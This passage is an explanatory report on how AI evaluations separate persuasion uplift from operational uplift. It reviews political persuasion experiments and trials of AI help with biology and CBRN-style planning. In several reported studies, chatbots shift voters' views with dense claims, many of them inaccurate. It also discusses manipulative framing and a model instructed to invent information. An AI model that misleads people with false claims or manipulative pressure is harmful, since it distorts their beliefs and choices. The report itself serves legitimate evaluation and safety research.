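# Measuring persuasion uplift against operational uplift in AI capability evaluations

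## What persuasion and operational help are, and why tests keep them apart

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Companies and government institutes run these evaluations, often before a model is released, partly to find out whether it could contribute to harm. Some of this work measures the system's effect on people. A chatbot may persuade someone, changing what they believe or want. It may also give operational help, such as a plan, instructions or a meeting place, which makes the person better at something even if their beliefs stay the same. A single message can have both effects, but evaluators usually study them in separate experiments with separate participants.

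*Persuasion uplift* is the extra change in people's beliefs or attitudes that an AI system causes, compared with a stated alternative such as a human persuader, a static text or no message. *Operational uplift* is the extra ability to carry out a task that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the tools that person would otherwise use. In both cases, the measured uplift depends heavily on which alternative researchers choose.

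### Persuasion, manipulation and operational help

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to mean influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Threats are classed as coercion instead. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is one kind of manipulation, but someone who plays on a friend's guilt may manipulate them without stating anything false.

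Not everyone uses these terms this way. Some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on persuasion and deception by language models. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent.

The line between honest argument and manipulation is also hard to draw in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Philosophers have trouble with the line too. A common test is whether the influence bypasses the target's reasoning. It flags a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into a donation, as expected, but it also flags a speaker who simply passes on a fact, because people accept most of what others tell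 them without conscious reasoning. Such a speaker is hardly manipulating anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) includes this among its objections to the test, and argues that the test also misses some cases of manipulation.

In practice, evaluators have recorded the method of persuasion separately from its result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour move. They call efficacy "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" because a participant who changed their mind may have met both good arguments and manipulative cues in the same chat. Persuasion uplift has the same limit, since it shows that a belief changed but not whether the change was justified.

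Operational help changes what a person can do. It includes plans, instructions, drafts, troubleshooting and *coordination information*, meaning facts that let several people act together, such as when and where to meet and who else is coming. AI's advantage over older tools may lie more in tutoring than in supplying facts. In early tests, Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) found that web search and language models often gave users broadly the same level of information, but that in some uses the models could coach a user through a problem in a way that search could not. The institute added that the models were frequently wrong and might even leave a novice worse off. Those models dated from 2023 and the frequency of errors has surely changed since, but negative uplift is still possible.

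### What "uplift" means

"Uplift" suggests an improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral phrase "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or nil. The guidelines also list competing uses of "uplift". In AI safety, it usually means a gain in human capability that might create or amplify a risk. In productivity research, it means any gain in human performance. OpenAI has rarely used the word, and when it has, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

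Marketing analysts also use the word "uplift". Their "uplift modelling" estimates which individuals will respond to a treatment such as an advertisement, so that a company can target them. *UpliftBench* (2026) uses the word in this marketing sense and compares 12 statistical methods for estimating such individual responses.

Even within AI safety, researchers disagree on how to calculate uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. A U of 1 means no gain, and a U of 5 means performance is five times as high with AI. If people score zero alone but above zero with AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

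The ratio is easy to read, but it can change how results rank. If AI help raises the success rate on one task from 2% to 4% and on another from 40% to 60%, the ratio is larger for the first task (2 against 1.5), even though the second task's success rate rises by ten times as many percentage points. On attitude scales, the ratio also depends on how the answers are numbered. A move from 2 to 4 on a scale numbered 1 to 5 gives a ratio of 2, but the same move gives a ratio of 3 if the scale is numbered 0 to 4. A difference from a stated alternative, which can be positive or negative, avoids this problem and works for both persuasion and operational uplift.

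### Control groups, baselines and averages

Suppose a town invites 1,000 residents to a park clean-up. Researchers pick 500 of them at random and give them an AI assistant to talk to about the event. The other 500, the *control group*, get only the invitation. Because the researchers chose at random, the two groups should otherwise be much alike, so the control group shows what would have happened without the assistant. The control group's condition, here the invitation alone, is the *baseline*.

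On the day, 150 people from the control group turn up (30%) and 180 from the group with the assistant (36%). The difference, 6 *percentage points*, is the estimate of the *average treatment effect*, which is how much the assistant changed attendance on average across everyone who could use it. A percentage point is the gap between two percentages. A newspaper could report the same result as a rise of 20 percent, since 180 is a fifth more than 150, and a reader who confuses the two will think the effect is more than three times as large as it was. The average may also hide opposing effects, since an assistant that brought in some residents and put off as many others would have an average effect of zero.

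"Baseline" can be confusing because it also means a measurement of the same people before the experiment starts. Persuasion studies often use both kinds of baseline. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated their belief on a scale of 0 to 100, then either chatted with a model or turned over static information cards, and then gave their final view. The before-and-after change in the chat group alone cannot show what effect the model had, because people's answers may shift after reading anything, so the card group serves as a comparison.

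Those cards argued for one side, as the model was instructed to do, so the study measures what a persuasive conversation adds to persuasive text. In a trial of operational help, by contrast, the control group typically has web search and the same task to complete, according to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the AI system does the task alone, to show whether the human contributed anything or only passed on the output.

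Persuasion studies compare one persuader with another, while task trials compare one tool with another. Persuasion studies mainly measure *attitude outcomes*, meaning what participants say they believe, support or intend. Task trials have to measure *behavioural outcomes*, meaning what participants do, such as finishing the task. Some persuasion studies record behaviour as well; Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for commitments, including one of money. A shift of 6 points on a belief scale and a gain of 6 percentage points in task completion are changes in different things, so the matching numbers don't show that the effects are equally large.

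The web-search baseline is getting harder to maintain. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and participants may consult a commercial chatbot at home or compare notes with someone in the other group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns about all of these. When AI does help, each tends to hide some of the uplift by making the control group more like the treatment group.

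### Who persuades, and who gets help

The human's role helps distinguish persuasion from operational help. The *target* is the person whose mind the system tries to change, and the *user* is the person who asks it for help.

In direct persuasion, the AI system talks to the person it is trying to persuade. For example, a chatbot argues to a resident that the town should build a bus lane, and researchers check whether the resident comes to agree. In task help, a user already knows what they want to do and asks the system for help. A residents' group might need a schedule and a list of permits for a street party, and researchers check whether the plan is complete.

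Suppose a supporter of the bus lane asks the AI system for a leaflet to win over the neighbours. The system helps the supporter produce a leaflet faster or better than before, which is operational uplift, but does not change the supporter's opinion. The leaflet is meant to persuade the neighbours, who may never have used a chatbot.

Either effect can occur without the other. If the system writes leaflets no more convincing than the supporter's own, but writes fifty versions in an hour, the operational uplift is large and the persuasion uplift per leaflet is zero. The total effect on the neighbourhood could still be considerable. An *influence operation*, an organised and usually covert attempt to change what a public believes or does, may use AI in this way. A test of whether one AI-written message is more convincing than one human-written message would not measure this gain.

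Researchers classify such help inconsistently. El-Sayed and colleagues count it as AI persuasion if the user can send out the generated text word for word, and they exclude general advice on how to be persuasive. The AI Safety Institute instead included it in its early research on malicious cyber capabilities. It asked a model to invent a convincing social media persona that could spread disinformation, and reported the result as evidence that models may enhance what novices can do. The institute did not measure whether the persona persuaded anyone or compare the models' output with what people could do unaided, so the result shows that the help was available but not how much it added.

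### Willingness and ability

In the park clean-up example, the 6 percentage points could have two sources. The assistant may have convinced some residents that the park was worth their Saturday, and it may have told others, who already planned to come, which gate to use. Evaluators cannot distinguish these effects using attendance alone.

In the simplest model, an act requires both willingness and ability. Security analysts have long used a version of this model, in which threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, which described a state's perception of threat as estimated capability times estimated intent. Because the factors are multiplied, the threat is zero if either one is zero, however large the other. Similarly, directions to the park won't get a resident there if they don't want to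 go, and neither will persuading them if they can't find out where it is.

Psychologists often use a fuller account of behaviour, the COM-B model, which Michie, van Stralen and West developed in 2011. It derives behaviour from capability, opportunity and motivation. Opportunity is whatever outside the person makes the act possible, such as a free Saturday or a community that approves. Motivation includes habit and emotion as well as considered belief, so someone who comes to the clean-up every year may need no persuading. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* summarises the model as requiring that a person want to do something more than they want to do the competing things. A resident may sincerely support the clean-up but prefer to sleep in.

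In *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations*, an interview study that applied the model, capability and opportunity also influence motivation. People may be more willing to do something once they learn that it is easy. Practical help can therefore raise willingness without any argument, which makes it harder to attribute each gain to one cause.

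The two-factor model also says little about what people expect of one another. Some acts make sense only in company. Consider this message:

"The march starts at noon on Saturday in the main square, and thousands are coming."

A committed supporter who did not know the time learns it from the message. For her the message is logistics, and its effect is *mobilisation*, which means getting someone who already agrees to act. A man with no firm opinion may take the crowd as a sign that the cause has merit, and for him the message is persuasion. Another supporter already knew the time but feared standing in the square with only a dozen others. The message leads her to expect a larger turnout, without changing her view of the cause or telling her anything new about how to get there. If everyone receives the message and knows that the others have too, that forecast becomes a shared expectation,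 and each person has a better reason to go because the others do.

Which kind of uplift this counts as depends on what she is asked. A survey about the cause would show no change. A survey about her plans would show a change of intention, which counts as an attitude outcome. A quiz on when and where to meet would also show no change for her, though it would detect the effect on the supporter who didn't know the meeting time.

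Splitting the sentence in two helps somewhat. Researchers could send some people only the time and place, and others only the claim about thousands. But a fixed time and place already suggests that somebody has organised the march and that others have heard of it, which faintly implies that it is popular. If only fifty people plan to come, the claim about thousands misrepresents the facts and may be manipulation under the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, but if enough people believe it, thousands may come.

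### Different help, different safeguards

Evaluators keep the two apart partly because the methods differ and partly because the division helps them identify what to fix. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the British institute published under its later name, lists "Human Influence" and criminal misuse as separate lines of work. For the first, the institute mainly runs laboratory studies in which people interact with AI systems. For the second, it has sent models a large set of requests for technical help with crime and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. It reports the gaps it finds to developers, who can then train their models to refuse such requests more reliably.

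Refusal training acts on what a user asks for, so it does little for someone who asks an innocent question about pensions and receives an hour of emotional pressure. The fault in that case is how the system conducts the conversation, which the remedies surveyed by El-Sayed and colleagues address: classifiers that detect manipulative text, prompts that steer a model away from producing it, and training on human feedback. A manipulation classifier would not flag an accurate list of times and addresses, whatever the user meant to do with it.

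Public health planners also try to match the remedy to the cause. *Physical health promotion for young people at ultra‐high risk for psychosis* describes the behaviour-change wheel, a planning tool built around COM-B that lists persuasion separately from training and enablement. Planners first work out which source of behaviour they need to address. The march shows why a wrong guess matters. If people turned out because of an inflated crowd estimate, correcting the estimate would address the cause. If they turned out because they finally learned the time and place, there would be no error to correct. The only safeguard left would be to withhold the information, and there would be little reason to do that for a lawful march.

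## Experiments on whether AI changes people's beliefs

Researchers usually measure persuasion uplift with a survey experiment. They ask people for an opinion, have an AI system argue with some of them, and then ask again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. Later experiments copy much of their method.

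### The standard design

Participants first passed a short writing test and agreed to take part. The researchers gave each of them a random political issue and asked them to rate their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned some participants to chat with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats ran for two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. Everyone then rated the same three statements again, and a month later the researchers surveyed some participants again to measure how much of the change remained.

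The effect is the same subtraction as in the park clean-up, with opinions in place of attendance:

*effect = average final opinion after the persuasive conversation − average final opinion in the baseline condition*

Starting opinions do not appear in the formula, and researchers collect them mainly for precision. Opinions may range from 0 to 100, and that spread can drown an effect of a few points. So researchers usually fit an equation to each person's answers:

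*final opinion = a + b × (1 in the persuasion group, 0 otherwise) + c × starting opinion + error*

The term *c* accounts for what the starting opinion predicts, and *b* is the effect. Starting opinions also show who disagreed at the outset, and those people tend to change their opinions more. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed.

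### What each baseline can show

When the baseline is a neutral chat, both groups spend time typing to a machine but only one reads an argument, so the difference between them shows how far the argument moved people compared with no argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, where the control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about a topic unrelated to politics. This comparison cannot show that the argument had to come from an AI system, since a good leaflet might have moved people as far.

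Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with a model to a 200-word message written by the same model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than GPT-4o's message did, which is 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. The interaction itself may not be the reason, because a seven-turn chat has room for far more material than a 200-word message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in two American studies that messages designed to engage people through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their studies were smaller than Hackenburg and colleagues', so they may have missed a modest difference.

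Comparing AI with a human persuader shows what would change if AI took over that person's job, so the result depends on who the person is. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants in 2023 and found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes. All of those experiments predate the models in the studies below.

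Campaign advertisements are a useful baseline because campaigns already buy them. But a thirty-second video and a ten-minute chat differ in length, medium and the effort they require from the audience, so if the chatbot is more persuasive, the comparison can't show which of these differences was responsible.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested AI persuasion around real elections. In August and September 2024, 2,306 US citizens stated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump and then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of them. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely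 Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The effects in the US presidential test may have been smaller because Americans had already heard so much about Harris and Trump.

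Waldron describes the 3.9 points as roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. By that measure, the pro-Trump model's effect was only about one and a half times that of the advertisements. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertising.

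The models also had to make their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Vargiu and Nai note that the models were worse at mobilisation, or getting existing supporters to vote, than at winning over opponents. This may be partly because supporters who already intend to vote can't become much more likely to do so. Rand said in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one in 25 participants in the US, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a changed voting intention, which is an attitude outcome rather than a vote.

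Lin's comparison with advertisements is weakened by its use of advertisement figures from older experiments with other participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tests advertisements and models in the same experiment. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched an advocate argue for the policy for 30 to 60 seconds, and others chatted with one of four models. Compared with the unrelated video, the advocate raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by an average of 20.3.

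Chen and colleagues also tested the minimum wage, but the direct comparison failed because the survey showed a blank page instead of the advertisement. They instead took the advertisement's effect from one of their earlier studies and reweighted it to match the new participants. The resulting estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models with no human comparison and found effects from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark has 19,145 participants in total, but it directly compares chatbots with advertising on only one issue.

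These figures also measure something different from Lin's. Chen and colleagues reduced a five-point agreement scale to a yes or a no, so a move from neutral to mild support counts as a full conversion, while a move from strong to mild opposition counts as no change. The 20 percentage points on tuition therefore cannot be ranked against the 10 points in Poland.

### Debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems against people who are good at persuasion. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or a machine. The AI systems beat randomly chosen crowd workers by 8.2 points on the 100-point scale. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people by 5.6 points and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9.

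The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation each and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters lost to the AI systems by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After the coaching, their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

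The researchers then held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In the first round, debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. Under the new limits, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6.

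This is good evidence that the advantage comes from volume rather than special rhetorical skill. It doesn't show whether length or speed matters more, because the researchers changed both together. The platform also restricted the humans in ways that real work might not. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and they were writing to strangers. A doorstep canvasser or a friend might do better.

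### Why dense factual claims seem to matter

The "levers" in the title of the 2025 study are the things a developer or user can change to make a model more persuasive. One is size, where a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, could matter more. Two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

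Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen candidate replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching one of the GPT-4o releases. An evaluator who tested only the largest models would miss this increase in a small model's persuasiveness.

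The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence, producing an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Some prompts based on the psychology of persuasion did worse than that basic prompt, including one that told the model to draw out the participant's views first.

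The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. Lin's experiment also supports this link, since Waldron reports that the models became far less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. So does the slowed-down AI system of 2026, which made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

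These results don't quite prove that the claims cause the change in belief. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also alter the tone and structure of a conversation. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues leaves three explanations open. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

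Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the 2025 study but found no overall gain across their models. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had another model rate the conversations, and found that heavy use of named sources and numbers had almost no relation to how much people changed their views. Factual density is still the best-supported explanation for the effects in the other three studies, but it seems less likely to apply generally than it did in 2025. Instructing a model to use facts may work only if the model would otherwise use too few, or if it can do so without becoming tedious.

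The claims need not be true. In the 2025 study, the more persuasive release of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% under the others. Rand attributes the inaccuracy to the number of claims, saying in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model required to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones. The researchers tried to check this explanation by telling one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. In the 2026 study, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the participant felt that the partner had made things up.

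### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In Lin's American experiment, about a third remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the chat.

A revised version of the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues reports the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the attitude experiments answered the same questions again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

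The studies used different models and issues, so their figures do not form a single curve, but most of the change in belief seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part can last for most of a year. This lasting change also eases an old concern about survey experiments, that participants may say whatever they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who was only being polite in November has little reason to give the same answer the next September. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

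### From belief to action

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action, which was how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because earlier petition experiments had suggested that the facts that change opinions are not always the ones that get people to act.

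Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking with the model, and donors gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers handed out a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect from either the model or the canvassers.

This is a behavioural outcome involving a small amount of real money. Giving was easy because the money was already available and the choice was part of the survey. Every participant was able to give and knew how, so the experiment held ability constant and measured willingness. That makes it a clean test of persuasion, but it provides little evidence about actions that take planning, such as finding the right office before it closes. When participants rated their partners afterwards, the model's largest lead was on *implementation intentions*, or concrete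 plans for when and how to act. That could reflect practical help, but the ratings record only impressions, and the model scored higher on every item.

The attitude experiments could miss changes in participants' practical knowledge. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies, and the call to action was the one most closely associated with opinion change. Some of these messages gave participants coordination information, telling them to phone a state representative that week or attend a council meeting on Tuesday. The experiment measured agreement with a policy, so the data don't show whether a participant learned when the council met. The calls to action may also have followed opinion change rather than caused it, since a model may suggest a phone call only once the participant has started to agree.

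The researchers also decided who would talk to the AI system. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests real interest. However, they had come to a website to do paid surveys, and participants in Lin's experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The experiments did not estimate how many people would hold such a conversation unpaid. If one person in twenty did, those people responded as the paid participants did, and nobody else was affected, the experimental effect of 13 points per conversation would come to about 0.65 points across the population, before any of it faded.

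## Trials of whether AI helps people carry out tasks

In the donation experiment, everyone could give and knew how, so only their willingness could vary. Trials of operational uplift instead try to keep willingness constant and measure ability. Researchers give all participants the same goal, randomly assign some to use an AI system and the others to use ordinary tools such as web search, and score how far each person gets. As long as pay and instructions motivate both groups equally, a gap in the scores reflects a difference in ability.

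*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) paid novices by the hour to do laboratory work, with a bonus for finishing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, asked participants to plan as a fictional attacker would and gave them a page about the attacker's life and motives. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Nobody in either trial had to want the outcome for its own sake. Neither trial was designed to detect whether an AI system made people more eager to act or talked them out of it.

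### Ratios, percentage points and the AI-alone group

The ratio U, which divides people's performance with AI by their performance alone, becomes unstable when few people succeed alone. Suppose 100 people try to repair a bicycle's gears, 50 with web search and 50 with a chatbot as well, and 4 people in the chatbot group succeed. The result then depends heavily on one or two people in the search group:

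| Successes with search only | Successes with chatbot | U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 2 | 4 percentage points |
| 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 4 | 6 percentage points |
| 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | infinite | 8 percentage points |

One lucky repair in the unaided group lowers U from infinity to 4 but changes the difference in success rates by only 2 percentage points. As Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, an infinite U would indicate a new capability if nobody could do the task unaided. But zero successes among 50 people is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, and the chatbot group's 8% is only about 1.4 times that.

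Percentage points make increases in rare successes look trivial. If AI raises the share of people who can do something dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the difference is only 0.4 percentage points, but five times as many people can now do it. If researchers publish the raw counts, readers can work out both the difference and the ratio.

For trials that include an AI-alone group, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio, which divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. Suppose 40% of people succeed alone, 60% succeed with AI, and the AI system succeeds in 75% of its own attempts. U is 1.5, but the second ratio is 0.8, so people would have done better to copy the system's answer. Without the AI-alone group, researchers would not notice this and might underestimate what people could do once they learned to rely on the system.

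*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had AI, novices who did not, AI systems alone and human experts on computer-based tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues took place in a physical laboratory, where a chatbot cannot do the work by itself, so it had only two groups.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and keeping cells alive, which together modelled a workflow from virus research. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not how to achieve it.

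All participants first took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. That gives a U of 0.79, with a plausible range from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the tasks, and the AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

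A later analysis was more favourable to AI. Because so few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access may have modestly lowered the success rate, but the estimated probability that it helped was about 85%.

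The first result counts people who completed three tasks, while the second estimates success on one. The pooled analysis also includes tasks that many participants completed, such as cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Even for the three core tasks, the pooled model gave a ratio of 1.32, because it used results on the easier tasks to help estimate the effect on the harder ones.

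Pooling the tasks is reasonable if AI helps about equally with each one, but the chat records suggest that it didn't. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but on another core task the models often gave incorrect technical details. The pooled estimate is probably the better guide to whether AI helped at all, but it is weaker evidence that AI would help someone complete the whole sequence. The researchers also chose this analysis only after seeing the low completion rates.

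The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and more of its members started the tasks. Hong and colleagues interpret this as AI lowering the barriers to starting. But participants could choose which tasks to attempt, so some may have started because the chatbot made the work seem manageable. Paying participants kept them coming to the laboratory but did not hold constant their willingness to try each task. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence against a large difference in motivation, but the researchers did not vary motivation separately.

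### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on the core tasks. When nearly everyone fails, even useful help may not measurably change the number of people who finish.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four of five and three of five, although the text describes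 only one additional success in the internet group, which would make its total two. By the reported totals, the gap fell from 40 percentage points to 20, partly because the internet group's higher success rate left less room for ChatGPT to show a benefit. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could hide a difference between the tools.

Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. This only helps if some people with AI can finish them, and it also pushes U towards infinity. A better solution, which they also recommend, is to divide the work into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even those who failed the one before. Researchers can then see where people fail, and can still measure whether AI helps with the fourth segment among people who failed the first.

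They also argue that formal significance tests make little sense for these trials because participants vary so much and samples are small. Detailed observation can reveal how AI helps. In an earlier version of the pilot, for instance, a chatbot kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. But five people per group are too few to establish how often the help would make a difference.

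### Plans that nobody carries out

Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans, which specialists then scored. The first of three groups planned with web search on one day and revised the plan with a pre-release AI model on another. The second group planned once with web search, and the third planned once with the model.

The study measures *generative* uplift, the gain when a model helps someone write a plan from scratch, by comparing the third group's plans with everyone's plans from web search. It measures *revisionist* uplift, the gain when a model helps someone improve an existing plan, by comparing the first group's plans before and after revision.

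The second comparison has no control group that revised its plan without AI, so revisionist uplift includes any improvement people would have made anyway by returning to their work for a second day. Before-and-after persuasion studies without a control group have the same problem. Asking the second group to come back and revise with web search could have separated the two effects.

Two panels scored each plan separately, without knowing whether a model had helped. Technical experts judged its accuracy, its completeness and how likely each step was to work. Operational experts judged whether the planner could carry out the non-scientific parts without being stopped. For the street party, the technical panel would check the stage wiring, and the operational panel would judge whether the group could get its permit and equipment in time. The operational score covers only this practical side,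 while operational uplift as defined earlier includes both technical and practical help.

The study counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, and by a statistically significant amount, in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons. Only the radiological field met that standard. The biological and nuclear fields showed no material uplift. In the chemical field, the model improved the operational scores of revised plans but not their technical scores.

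In at least one field, the generative and revisionist results differed significantly in opposite directions, so a model that helps people start a plan may make an existing one worse, or the reverse. Requiring both comparisons to agree guards against errors from the missing control group, but a model that helped only with revision would then never count as giving material uplift.

The quality of the model's instructions predicted uplift poorly. Experts rated them as expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, yet three of the four fields showed no material uplift. Amazon retrained the model on the problems found in the radiological field and updated its content filter. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

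### Safe tasks in place of dangerous ones

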